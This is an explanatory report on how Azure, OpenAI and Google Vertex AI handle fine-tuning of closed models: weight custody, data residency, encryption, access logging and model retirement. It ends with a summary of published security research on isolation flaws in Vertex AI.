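In the published points, the companies don't say how Microsoft must protect the weights, whether OpenAI may inspect the machines that hold them, how soon Microsoft would have to report a theft, or whether it must delete its copies when the licence ends. Microsoft does have a financial reason to be careful, because a theft that damaged OpenAI would damage Microsoft too. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, a stake worth about $135 billion, and it is due a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Amazon has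 a similar interest in Anthropic as an investor, but these incentives don't oblige either company to take specific security measures.

### A tuning job on Foundry

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples wants to tune GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort its messages. On Microsoft's platform, the bank first prepares a file of training examples and, optionally, a second file for validation.

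The bank uploads these files to its Foundry resource, its own instance of the service, so the examples are in the service before the job begins, unlike on Bedrock. Microsoft says that they stay in the customer's Azure tenant (the area of Azure that belongs to one organisation), in the same geography as the resource, and that the customer can delete them at any time.

An employee then fills in a form to create the tuned model, choosing a training method, a base model, a training tier and the files. In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with the right answer. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, Azure also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a model, and in April 2026 Microsoft added three versions of GPT-4.1 as graders (Microsoft, 2026).

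The bank can also start from a model it has already tuned. This avoids repeating the earlier training, but the new model still depends on the same OpenAI base.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says the service uses low-rank adaptation, so each training job produces an adapter. AWS never said whether it fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku this way. This is reassuring for OpenAI, because storing adapters for a thousand customers does not mean storing a thousand more copies of GPT. However, Microsoft may merge adapters into the base weights at deployment, which would create full-size copies.

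The bank can pause a job once the job has completed a training step. Microsoft then saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the partly trained model, which the bank can deploy or train further. It can also copy checkpoints to other regions and to other subscriptions (Azure's billing units) in the same tenant.

Deploying a finished model, which makes it available for use, requires a separate permission from training it. According to Microsoft, an employee with the Azure AI User role may train a model, but only an Azure AI Owner may deploy one. The bank can therefore let its data scientists experiment while someone else decides what goes live. It can also create a custom role that combines both permissions, which is convenient but lets one person train and deploy a model without a second person's review.

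Microsoft promises that a tuned model is available only to the customer whose data was used to tune it, and that the customer can delete it. As with Haiku, the customer has exclusive use of the model but does not possess it.

### Encryption at rest, with an exception

Microsoft encrypts stored files by default with AES-256, a standard cipher, using keys it manages. The customer can add its own key. Microsoft called this double encryption in its November 2024 terms, *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. By May 2026 the wording had changed, but Microsoft still described its own keys as the baseline for all stored data. The customer's key therefore adds a second layer of encryption, and withdrawing it should make a file unreadable even though Microsoft still has the other key.

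This option clearly covers the bank's training files, but it is less clear whether it covers tuned models. Microsoft says it encrypts tuned models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", a qualification that appears in both the 2024 and 2026 versions. It does not say there which key it uses. Some preview features may not support customer-managed keys.

Microsoft may have made the exception for deployed models only because a running model must be readable in memory. But data in memory is not usually considered "at rest", so a statement about encryption at rest would not normally need this exception. The wording also allows for an unencrypted copy on a disk near the machines that serve the model. A cautious customer would assume that its key protects the tuned model in storage but not once the model is deployed. To get rid of the model, the customer would remove the deployment as well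 as withdraw the key.

The customer's key does not cover OpenAI's base weights. Microsoft's data terms are about customers' data and do not describe how Microsoft encrypts the base weights.

In 2024 Microsoft also said that it isolated customers' interactions with models through measures including "exclusive access to allocated GPU memory" (GPUs are the chips that run the models). It had removed this statement by May 2026. Microsoft may not have changed anything in its data centres, but customers can no longer point to the statement.

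Microsoft also loosened its promise about customers' training data between the two versions. In 2024, it said without qualification that it did not use training data customers uploaded for fine-tuning to improve any base model, its own or another company's. In 2026, it says it does not use the data to train foundation models "without your permission or instruction". A customer that gives no permission is probably no worse off, but it now has to know what counts as permission.

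### Where data and weights may travel

Azure customers choose a tier for training and a tier for deployment. The choice of tier affects price and availability, and determines whether the customer gets data residency, a commitment to keep data in a particular place.

That commitment still applies to regional training, which Microsoft calls Standard. When Microsoft introduced Global training, it told customers with residency requirements to use Standard training in North Central US, East US 2 or Sweden Central. Not every model is available in all three regions. In April 2026, Microsoft listed only North Central US and Sweden Central for GPT-4o mini.

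Global training costs less and is more widely available, but it does not guarantee data residency. Microsoft launched it for customers in twelve regions, including Brazil South, Japan East and South Africa North, and had extended it to 26 by October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Customers can start a job from any of these regions, but the job may run elsewhere, so the list does not show that OpenAI's weights are in 26 places. Microsoft says its Developer tier for training costs half as much as Global because it uses spot capacity, which is spare computing power that a cloud host sells at a discount and can take back.

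The table lists the four main deployment options and what each implies for the tuned weights. These implications are inferences from where the model has to run.

| Choice | Where the customer's data may go | Where the tuned weights may go |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Stays in the chosen region | The same region |
| Global training | May leave the customer's geography | Wherever the job runs, at least during training |
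| Developer training | Probably as for Global | Probably as for Global |
| Standard deployment | Prompts stay in the chosen geography, but may move between regions inside it | Regions inside that geography |
| Data zone deployment | Prompts stay in the United States, or in the European Union | Anywhere in the same zone |
| Global deployment | Prompts may go to any geography where the model is deployed | Any of those geographies |
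| Developer deployment | No residency | Potentially anywhere the model runs |

With Global and data zone deployments, Microsoft still promises to store data at rest in the customer's geography, and only the processing moves. The distinction between storage and processing is clear for a prompt, because the machine can discard the text after answering, but a tuned model has to stay loaded for as long as it is taking requests. If a European bank chose a Global deployment, its adapter, including whatever it has retained of customers' messages, could be in a data centre on another continent for months without Microsoft breaching its storage promise.

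Microsoft offers the Developer deployment as a cheap way to evaluate a tuned model, but it provides neither data residency nor a service guarantee. Testing can easily involve real messages, so this tier is a risk for customers with data residency obligations.

When Microsoft simplified its fine-tuning form, it added an option to deploy the model as soon as training ends, and advertised it for the Global and Developer tiers. A bank that trained in Sweden to meet data residency requirements could also lose residency by selecting that option.

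Before Microsoft allowed Global deployment of tuned models, customers often copied them by hand from region to region, as Microsoft acknowledged, so they knew where the copies were.

### Who screens for harm

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so someone has to hold the duty of screening. On Azure that is Microsoft.

After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses with its own risk and safety metrics. A checkpoint from a paused job has to go through the same evaluation before the customer can use it. The service records only whether the model is deployable. This limits how much information about a customer's business ends up in Microsoft's logs, but it also leaves little evidence of why a model failed or how narrowly it passed.

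Microsoft's data terms do not mention screening the training examples, though Microsoft may do so anyway. A check on the finished model can find only the harmful behaviour it tests for, and screening the examples as well could catch some of what it misses.

Once the model is in use, filters check prompts and answers, and a separate system looks for patterns of abuse over time. In 2024, Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days for this second purpose. It now says that a sample goes to automated review, often by another AI model, and that the automated reviewers store nothing. Human reviewers can read text that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern.

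The human reviewers are Microsoft employees. They retrieve individual requests by number from specially secured workstations, and a team manager must approve each access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there. Large customers with a Microsoft account team ("managed customers") can apply for an exemption from storage and human review, although automated review may continue. An exempt customer can confirm the exemption in its account settings, where ContentLogging is set to "false".

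OpenAI is not part of this process. Microsoft says that customers' prompts, answers and training data are not available to OpenAI, and that the models do not interact with OpenAI's services. If Microsoft's staff found that a customer had fine-tuned a GPT model for fraud, OpenAI would learn of it only if Microsoft chose to report it or had already agreed to do so. Neither company has said whether Microsoft shares statistics or general findings with OpenAI.

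This is good for the customer's privacy but less good for OpenAI, because Microsoft sees the misuse on Azure that a closed model's developer would normally see. On Bedrock, Anthropic at least requires human review for its two Fable models.

### OpenAI stops offering fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning from its own platform. A customer who posted the email in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quoted OpenAI as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". OpenAI gave no reason in its public notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out three dates:

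- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start.
- **2 July 2026:** organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create new jobs.
- **6 January 2027:** the remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

Tuned models keep working until OpenAI deprecates the base model. OpenAI normally calls a model "deprecated" from the day it announces the retirement, which may be many months before the shutdown, but its schedule suggests that tuned models last until a shutdown date. When OpenAI announced o4-mini's retirement in April 2026, it gave the base and tuned versions the same shutdown date, 23 October 2026. It also set that date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

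OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. If it announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 mini on 7 January 2027, a bank with a tuned version could expect to use it until early July, but the bank could not train a replacement at OpenAI. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on it would be wasted. A tuned model stops working when its base model is retired, although OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity for continued access to a retired model.

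For two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, the interval is nearly two years. OpenAI stopped new training on them in October 2024 and scheduled the tuned versions to run until October 2026.

OpenAI could still tune models for selected customers by arrangement, since the word "self-serve" doesn't rule that out. After 6 January 2027, everyone else will need a cloud host to fine-tune a closed OpenAI model, if any still offers fine-tuning.

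### What Azure still tunes

Microsoft, by contrast, was extending fine-tuning in the spring of 2026. On 26 February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that existing customers could continue to train these two models "only on Microsoft Foundry". It reported that hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of them. On 16 April, Microsoft opened Global training of o4-mini to customers in more than 13 regions. Six days later, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini from its own API in October, and its notice on fine-tuning followed in May.

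Microsoft does not appear to have issued its own notice in response to that one. OpenAI's dates apply to OpenAI's platform, and Azure has separate dates. When Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's Q&A site whether the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT affected Azure, the accepted answer was that only the Azure date mattered.

From February 2026, customers who already used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Azure could fine-tune them there but not through OpenAI. By May, according to the user worried about GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI offered only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning.

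Azure may also have dropped GPT-4.1 before OpenAI did. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions from Azure on 14 October, while OpenAI had scheduled only the nano version for shutdown. If both kept to these plans, an existing OpenAI customer could still start a fine-tuning job on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI in December 2026, but not on Azure.

It is unclear which closed OpenAI models Azure accepts for new fine-tuning jobs in December 2026. The February extension suggests that existing GPT-4o customers still have access, but it did not apply to new customers. A company that has never fine-tuned a GPT model cannot start at OpenAI, and Azure may not accept it either.

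Models that customers have already tuned may last longer on Azure. In 2025, Microsoft announced that it would continue to deploy and run tuned models after their base model had been retired from ordinary sale. To do so, Microsoft must keep a working copy of the base weights. Microsoft may therefore still hold a model's weights after Azure lists it as retired.

Customers can also fine-tune open-weight models in Foundry, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They could train gpt-oss-20b almost anywhere, so losing any one host would matter less. Microsoft has chosen an arrangement between open and closed for its own MAI models. It plans to license the weights to companies but allow them to run the models only in Azure, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026).

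### The five questions for Azure

The answers below are for OpenAI's closed models on Foundry.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where are the base weights? | On Microsoft's machines, in every region that runs the model or trains it. OpenAI has its own copies and, since April 2026, may sell its models through any cloud. |
| Who can reach them? | Microsoft, under a licence that runs through 2032. Customers can only send prompts and training jobs. The companies have not published any right for OpenAI to inspect Microsoft's copies. |
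| Who can read the training data? | The customer, and Microsoft's training software during the job. Microsoft says that neither OpenAI nor other customers can. |
| Who holds the tuned model, and who can delete it? | Microsoft stores it as an adapter in the customer's Foundry resource. The customer can delete it. Microsoft promises encryption at rest only while the model is not deployed. |
| Who can end the service? | Microsoft sets the retirement dates on Azure, and may run tuned models beyond them. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning applies to its own platform. |

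## Gemini on Google's Vertex AI

Google develops the Gemini models and runs the cloud where customers fine-tune them, so no outside company receives the base weights on Vertex AI. By contrast, Anthropic had to deliver Claude 3 Haiku to AWS, and OpenAI licensed its weights to Microsoft. Google's service was also the only one of the three that was clearly still growing in late 2026. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3 models generally available that October, seven months after Bedrock closed Haiku to new fine-tuning jobs.

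In 2026, Google folded Vertex AI into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a larger product for building and running AI agents, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Some of Google's code samples still use the name Vertex AI.

### One company in two roles

Google both develops Gemini and runs the cloud that hosts it, so no contract divides the duty to protect the weights. If a careless engineer or a software flaw exposes them, Google is at fault and bears the loss. Google can also, at least in principle, inspect any machine that holds Gemini, whereas Anthropic can't enter the AWS accounts that hold Claude.

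This also removes a possible check, since Gemini has no outside developer to press Google about security. Such a developer would have its own reasons to do so, and could ask for contract terms requiring inspections or prompt notice of a security breach.

For customers, the difference matters most for their training data. AWS and Microsoft can promise that a customer's examples never reach the model's developer, which is a separate company. Google is both the developer and the cloud provider, so it can only promise that one part of the company won't misuse data held by another. In its 2023 white paper on adapter tuning, Google promised not to log customers' prompts and training data, or use them to improve its foundation models, without permission. It may keep that promise as well as AWS and Microsoft keep theirs.

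All this applies only to Google's own models. Google sells access to Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok on the same platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). For those models, Google is an outside host, like Amazon.

### Training in a tenant project

The white paper is the most detailed public account of how Google's tuning works, but its details were current as of 11 July 2023, months before Google released Gemini, and Google warned that they could change. Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning still refers readers to the paper, so the basic design is probably the same.

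In Google's cloud, a project holds a customer's machines, storage buckets and permissions, much as an account does in Amazon's. Google runs a separate tenant project for each customer project, so a bank with one project for retail customers and another for companies would have two tenant projects.

A tuning job works as follows:

1. Virtual machines in the tenant project load the frozen base weights. They use graphics chips or TPUs, Google's own AI chips.
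2. The same machines load the bank's training examples.
3. The training program computes gradients and updates only the adapter.
4. During training, the program saves checkpoints of the adapter to a bucket in the tenant project that is reserved for this customer.
5. At the end, it saves the finished adapter to the same bucket. Google automatically deletes temporary checkpoints within 30 days.

As Google describes it, the bucket holds adapters and the base weights are on the machines, so a thief who reached only the bucket would not get Gemini. Google did not say where the machines load the base weights from or whether they keep a copy on disk.

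Vertex AI loads the base weights for each job into a tenant project that serves one customer, whereas Bedrock runs every customer's job in the same account as the developer's weights. Vertex AI's design is good for privacy because two customers' training examples are never in the same project. But it also creates more readable copies of Gemini, with one in each customer's project at least while a job is running.

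The isolation between a customer's project and its tenant project therefore protects Google as well as the customer. Almost anyone can get access to the customer's side. In Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, learners tune Gemini 3.5 Flash from a personal Google account. Security researchers have also found flaws in Vertex AI's isolation.

In supervised fine-tuning, customers supply only examples and a few settings, which gives an attacker little to work with. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which Google added later, also accepts customers' code. Up to 16 reward functions, the counterpart of Azure's graders, score the model's answers between −1 and 1. According to Google Cloud, a reward function can be Python code written by the customer, which Google runs in a managed sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the code from other systems. An attacker who could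 escape the sandbox would be inside Google's systems. The sandbox may be far from the machines that hold the weights, but Google Cloud doesn't say so in its overview.

### Where the training data goes

Google made two statements in the white paper that are hard to reconcile. In its security notes, it said a customer's input data "remains confined to the user's storage bucket" in the customer's project throughout training. But in its description of the training process, it said machines in the tenant project load the training dataset. The second statement must be right, because a program has to read examples to compute a loss on them.

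Google probably meant that the original file stays in the customer's bucket and the job reads a temporary copy, as on Bedrock. However, Google may also store a second copy. Google Cloud's documentation for tuning Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 listed "the transformed dataset" among the user data it stores in the job's region. "Transformed" presumably means converted into a format the training program can use.

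Google Cloud did not say there how long it keeps the transformed dataset. The 30-day limit in the white paper applies to temporary checkpoints. A bank that has to erase a person's messages should ask Google about this copy, because deleting its own file may not be enough.

In a footnote to the same security notes, Google said that it did not yet support three protections that the main text described as available: encrypting training data with the customer's own key, choosing the service account (an identity for software) that reads the data, and keeping the data inside a network perimeter.

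### Serving from a shared model

After training, Google uploads the adapter to a storage bucket in a tenant project that belongs to its prediction service. It then deploys the adapter to an endpoint in the bank's own project, and the bank can send prompts to that endpoint. The base model stays in the shared service.

When the bank sends a prompt, the prediction service fetches the adapter from the bucket and keeps a cached copy to speed up later requests. It sends the adapter and the prompt to the base model, which applies the adapter while computing the answer. Google said that the service doesn't store the request.

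Because adapters are small, sending one with every prompt adds little delay. Google described the delay as typically negligible compared with the time a large model takes to answer.

Vertex AI doesn't merge adapters into Gemini's base weights, which limits how many copies of Gemini exist. Microsoft has not said whether it merges adapters into base weights on Azure.

Customers are less separated from each other during inference than during training, because many customers' prompts and adapters pass through the same service. Its software has to apply the right adapter to each prompt and discard it afterwards. Google said customers could delete their adapters at any time, but did not say how quickly the cached copy would disappear.

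More recent statements fit this design. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that adapters let the company reuse its existing serving infrastructure. Since June 2026, customers have been able to use one quota of reserved capacity for both base and tuned Gemini 3 models. From Gemini 3 onwards, though, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for requests to a tuned model.

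### Access Transparency

Google's staff can enter a customer's tenant project if they have a valid business justification. Google's examples are a customer's request for debugging help and a system outage. Access Transparency logs these visits for the customer, along with the reason staff gave.

If the bank's tuning job failed and the bank asked for help, a Google engineer might open the tenant project to look for the cause. The bank should then find a log entry that matches its support request. It can ask Google to explain any entry that matches neither a request nor a known outage. Bedrock's key logs, by contrast, don't cover what Amazon's staff do.

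Access Transparency logs access but doesn't prevent it, so the engineer may have already seen or copied the training examples by the time the bank reads the entry. A separate control, Access Approval, requires Google staff to get the customer's permission first.

The customer must also trust Google to keep the log accurate and complete, because Google writes the entries and the customer has no second record to compare them with. An intruder who exploited a software flaw, or an employee who bypassed the logging, might leave no entry.

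Access Transparency does even less for the base weights, because it gives customers logs of access to their own content, and the weights belong to Google. An engineer who entered a tenant project to copy Gemini might appear in the bank's log with a plausible reason, and the bank could not tell what the engineer had taken.

Google also said it required multi-party authentication for "many of the administrative processes" around stored adapters, but did not list those processes. Multi-party authentication requires more than one person to take part, which can prevent some misuse by a single employee.

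Access Transparency may not cover every part of a tuning job today. In 2023, Google said it would become available for stored adapters only with the general release. Google Cloud now lists it for the platform as a whole, but warns that some generative AI features lack some of the platform's security controls. Agent Registry, the platform's catalogue of AI agents, doesn't have Access Transparency. Google Cloud also lists controls by model, and its rows for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cover only live requests, batch jobs and cached prompts. A bank that relies on the log should ask Google to confirm that it covers tuning.

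### What customers can tune now

By late November 2026, customers could use supervised fine-tuning on four Gemini 3 models. The dates come from Google Cloud.

| Model | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20 May 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 June 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | None announced | 19 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None announced | 20 November 2026 |

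All four belong to Google's faster, cheaper Flash lines. Customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google has not announced tuning for any Gemini 3 Pro model, or for the four Gemini 4 models it made generally available in October and November. Google's strongest weights therefore don't seem to enter tenant projects for tuning. Google may still add tuning for these models later, since tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived 11 weeks after the model did.

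Besides supervised fine-tuning, Vertex AI offers preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and trains the model to produce the better kind more often. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends supervised fine-tuning on the better answers first. Reinforcement fine-tuning has been in preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash since June 2026 and often needs only dozens to a few hundred prompts.

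To start a supervised fine-tuning job, the bank puts a file of examples in its own storage bucket. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The bank then picks a base model and a region, and can adjust the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the adapter size.

The adapter size sets the rank of the adapter's two thin matrices. Google Cloud offered sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At size 4, an adapter for the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix in the earlier example would have 65,536 parameters. Google uses size 4 in its tutorial, where a job with up to 1,000 examples takes about 45 minutes.

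In 2023, Google described training datasets of hundreds of examples. By Gemini 2.5, it accepted up to 10 million text examples in a file of up to one gigabyte, so a single job could put years of a bank's messages into a tenant project. Google also excluded supervised fine-tuning from its service-level agreements, which promise a minimum level of service.

While the job runs, the bank can watch charts of the loss and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. When it finishes, the bank gets an endpoint for the tuned model and, by default, one for each checkpoint. Google Cloud explains how to test and delete a tuned model but doesn't describe a way to download one.

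In the tutorial's clean-up step, Google gives a command that deletes the bucket holding the learner's examples, and notes that learners can delete the endpoint separately in the console. A customer who runs only that command still has a tuned model on Google's machines.

### Keys, perimeters and locations

Google has added controls since July 2023. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* includes a customer's own key and service account as optional settings for tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 3 gained support for customer-managed keys with general availability in October 2026, which suggests that customers who tuned these models in preview could not use their own keys.

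The key protects the tuned model and the tuning job's resources. It must be in the same region as the job's computing resources. The customer can rotate or disable the key. Disabling it should make the stored adapter unreadable, but might not immediately affect a cached copy.

By default, the job runs under a service account that Google manages. If the bank uses its own service account instead, it can limit which files the job may read. But the bank must still let Google's account create temporary credentials for that account, so Google's software continues to run the job.

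VPC Service Controls, the network perimeter, limits where requests can come from. In the white paper, Google described using it to make an endpoint available only from inside the perimeter. That would make it harder for a criminal with an employee's stolen password to use the bank's tuned model from outside. The perimeter isn't designed to keep out Google's own staff.

According to Google Cloud, custom model weights stay where the customer chose to store them, while the choice of endpoint determines where tuning and inference happen. For Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Google Cloud warned that it could move the computation for a tuning job to "other US or EU regions" with available chips. It called this "transparent to users", which in software usually means that users don't notice it. It did not say whether a job that began in Europe could move to the United States.

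The rules for Gemini 3 are clearer. Customers tune through a US or an EU endpoint, and Google says that the processing stays in the area they choose. This suits a European bank, but not a bank that needs to keep everything in one country outside the US and the EU. For example, a Japanese bank has been able to use the untuned Gemini 3.8 Flash with processing in Japan since 9 November, but to tune the model it would have to send its examples to the US or the EU.

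Since 2 November, customers have also been able to serve tuned Gemini 3 models worldwide. To do so, they have to copy the model to Google's "global" location and deploy the copy there. On Azure, choosing a Global deployment is enough to let the tuned weights move elsewhere, so Google's extra step makes it harder to move them by accident. But it creates a second stored model, which the customer would presumably have to delete separately. Google Cloud did not say in its announcement whether the customer's key protects that copy. It doesn't allow customer-managed keys with the global endpoint for Memory Bank, another platform feature.

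### When the base model retires

Google typically releases a stable model with a retirement date. A month before that date, Google Cloud blocks new access to the model, including for tuning. After the date, nobody can use it.

When Google discontinues a Gemini model, it also discontinues the versions customers have fine-tuned from it. A customer called dflorez asked on Google's community forum about a notice that listed the fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash as discontinued along with the base models. Google recommended moving to Gemini 2.0 models. It shut those down on 1 June 2026, so customers who had switched to them had to move again.

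Cristobal, in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, reported that a tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the base model's planned end date as its own expiry date. The customer asked whether each retirement would mean paying for tuning again. The reply was only that the model was still supported and that policies could change. In practice, the customer must pay for another tuning job and test the result, because the old adapter won't fit a new base model.

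Gemini 2.5 customers had a more serious problem, because for a while they had no newer model to tune. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production pointed out that Google planned to retire the model on 17 June 2026 but offered no tuning for Gemini 3. On 2 April, Google postponed the retirement of three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October (Google Cloud, *Vertex AI release notes*, 2026). Tuning for Gemini 3 became generally available three days after the new retirement date. Customers who wanted to switch in time had to rely on a preview, and they still had no Pro model to tune.

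It is unclear whether tuned Gemini 2.5 models still work in December 2026. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer with a tuned model found a retirement date of 20 October on Google's cloud pages, but no shutdown date on the pages for Google's separate developer service. Google announced Gemini 2.0's retirement in its release notes, but had made no similar announcement for these Gemini 2.5 models by 23 November.

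Google also doesn't say what happens to a stored adapter after its base model retires. The adapter would be useless as a model, but it could still retain parts of the bank's messages, so it would be safer for the bank to delete it. The bank also can't ask a second company for an extension, which it could do on Bedrock.

### The five questions for Vertex AI

The answers below are for Gemini models on Google's platform. Those about training and serving rely partly on the 2023 design.

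| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where are the base weights? | On Google's machines. Tuning jobs load them into tenant projects, and a shared service holds them to answer requests. |
| Who can reach them? | Google, which is both developer and host. Customers can only send prompts and tuning jobs, as long as the wall around the tenant project holds. |
| Who can read the training data? | The customer, Google's training software, and Google staff with a valid business justification. Access Transparency should record visits by staff, but customers should confirm that it covers tuning. |
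| Who holds the tuned model, and who can delete it? | Google stores it as an adapter. The customer can delete it, or disable the key if it chose its own. Google describes no way to download it. |
| Who can end the service? | Google alone. It sets the base model's retirement date, and tuned versions stop working with the base. |

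## Isolation flaws found in Vertex AI

Between November 2024 and July 2026, security researchers published at least five reports of weaknesses in how Google's AI services separate customers, jobs and models. In two of them, researchers read trained models from a Google tenant project. No report shows anyone taking the base weights of Gemini or any other closed model.

Isolation can fail in three ways. Someone who already has some access to a customer's project, such as an employee with limited permissions, can take the customer's tuned models. An outsider with no access to the project can reach those models. Or someone can reach the developer's base weights, which would hurt the developer more than the other two failures.

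Most of the reports come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that look for such problems and so has a reason to describe them in strong terms. Unit 42 tested Vertex AI in its own projects, and its reports describe what an attacker could have done rather than thefts from real customers.

### ModeLeak

Besides tuning Gemini, Vertex AI customers can run their own training code, in what Google calls a custom job, and deploy models they built or downloaded. In both cases, Google's machines run code that Google did not write. That code has all the permissions of the service account it runs under.

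Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a flaw in each of these features. The Hacker News (2024) covered the findings in November and named Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty as the researchers.

The flaw in custom jobs was in the account they ran under. Google ran each job as a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages so that its service can reach a customer's files. By default, this agent could read, change and delete the contents of every storage bucket in the customer's project, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A person whose only permission was to create custom jobs could use the agent to do all of this. At the bank from the earlier examples, a junior data scientist with that permission could have read every customer record in the project.

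The researchers also downloaded software images (packaged programs) from restricted Google repositories. They could not work out how much of Google's software was exposed.

Vertex AI failed to isolate deployed models from each other. Unit 42 deployed a model containing hidden code, as a customer might do by accident after downloading a model from a public collection. The code ran in the tenant project under an account that Google uses to serve customers' models. This account had read-only access, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But they were able to use it to copy every model deployed from the same customer project, including other teams' models.

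They also found the adapters of tuned language models in the tenant project's storage buckets. Google had disabled the export button for those models, so an attacker could have obtained a file that the customer who paid for the tuning could not download.

Unit 42's warning that a thief could use stolen adapters to replicate a company's tuning is overstated for closed models, because the thief would not have the base weights. Without them, it would also be hard to extract any training data that the adapter retained. The exposure of customers' own models was more serious, because the researchers copied those whole and a thief could run them.

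The adapters' location fits the design in Google's 2023 white paper. If Google had merged each adapter into the base weights before deployment, the same bucket would have held full copies of Google's model. If Microsoft merges adapters on Azure, a similar flaw there could expose full copies of the model.

One of Unit 42's screenshots shows a model evaluation from December 2023, so at least some of the testing probably happened many months before publication. Unit 42 does not name the language model it tuned, which may have been a predecessor of Gemini.

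According to Unit 42, Google has "implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues". Google's changes and their date are not public, and work from 2026 suggests that the fixes were narrow.

### The same identities in 2026

Fourteen months after ModeLeak, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, reported a flaw in Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads a customer's computing work over a cluster of machines. A user with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could take full control of the cluster's main machine and act as its service agent. This was the same type of agent that ran custom jobs in ModeLeak, and it could still read and write the customer's storage buckets and BigQuery data. It could not change who had access to what, because Google had limited the scope of its credentials.

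Shparaga and Hasson found a similar problem in Agent Engine, where customers run AI agents. A user with permission to update an AI agent could act as its service agent and so read chat sessions, the AI agent's stored memories, and files in the customer's buckets.

Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. When XM Cyber published in January 2026, the permissions were still the default. Google may therefore have closed the route that Unit 42 found in 2024 without reducing the permissions of the identity that the route gave access to.

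Unit 42's *Double Agents* followed in March 2026, a date that comes from The Hacker News (2026). Despite the similar title, this was separate work. Unit 42 deployed an agent of its own and used it to obtain the Agent Engine identity. That identity crossed three boundaries:

- In the customer's project, it could read every storage bucket.
- In Google's software registry, it could list and download restricted images, including those at the core of Agent Engine.
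- In the tenant project, it could read the files Google had used to deploy the agent.

Those deployment files named another restricted Google bucket, but the identity had no permission to open it. The scope of the agent's credentials also covered Gmail and Google Drive, though Google doesn't grant the other permission an agent would need to read them.

Unit 42 asked whether an attacker could have altered Google's production images, potentially spreading harmful software to other customers. Google answered that its controls prevent the service agent from altering the images, but Unit 42 doesn't describe a test of this claim.

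*Double Agents* matters for tuning mainly because the bank keeps its training examples in its own bucket. If the bank also ran an agent in the same project, anyone who took over that agent could read the examples without accessing the tuning job. *Double Agents* does not report access to tuned models.

### From one customer's project into another's

All of these attacks required either a user account in the customer's project or a customer who deployed something harmful. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit without either. Ori Hadad, also at Unit 42, found it with the help of a language model that searched the code for risky patterns.

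The flaw was in the software kit that customers install on their own computers to use Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the kit picked one. It checked that the bucket existed but not that the customer owned it, so a stranger who owned the bucket could receive the upload and replace it with a harmful file. In Hadad's tests, the stranger had enough time to do this in the roughly two and a half seconds before Vertex AI read the file.

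The attack worked only if the customer had not already used the default bucket in that region and then went on to deploy the model. A company that only tunes Gemini doesn't upload models this way, but it would have been at risk if another team uploaded its own model from the same project.

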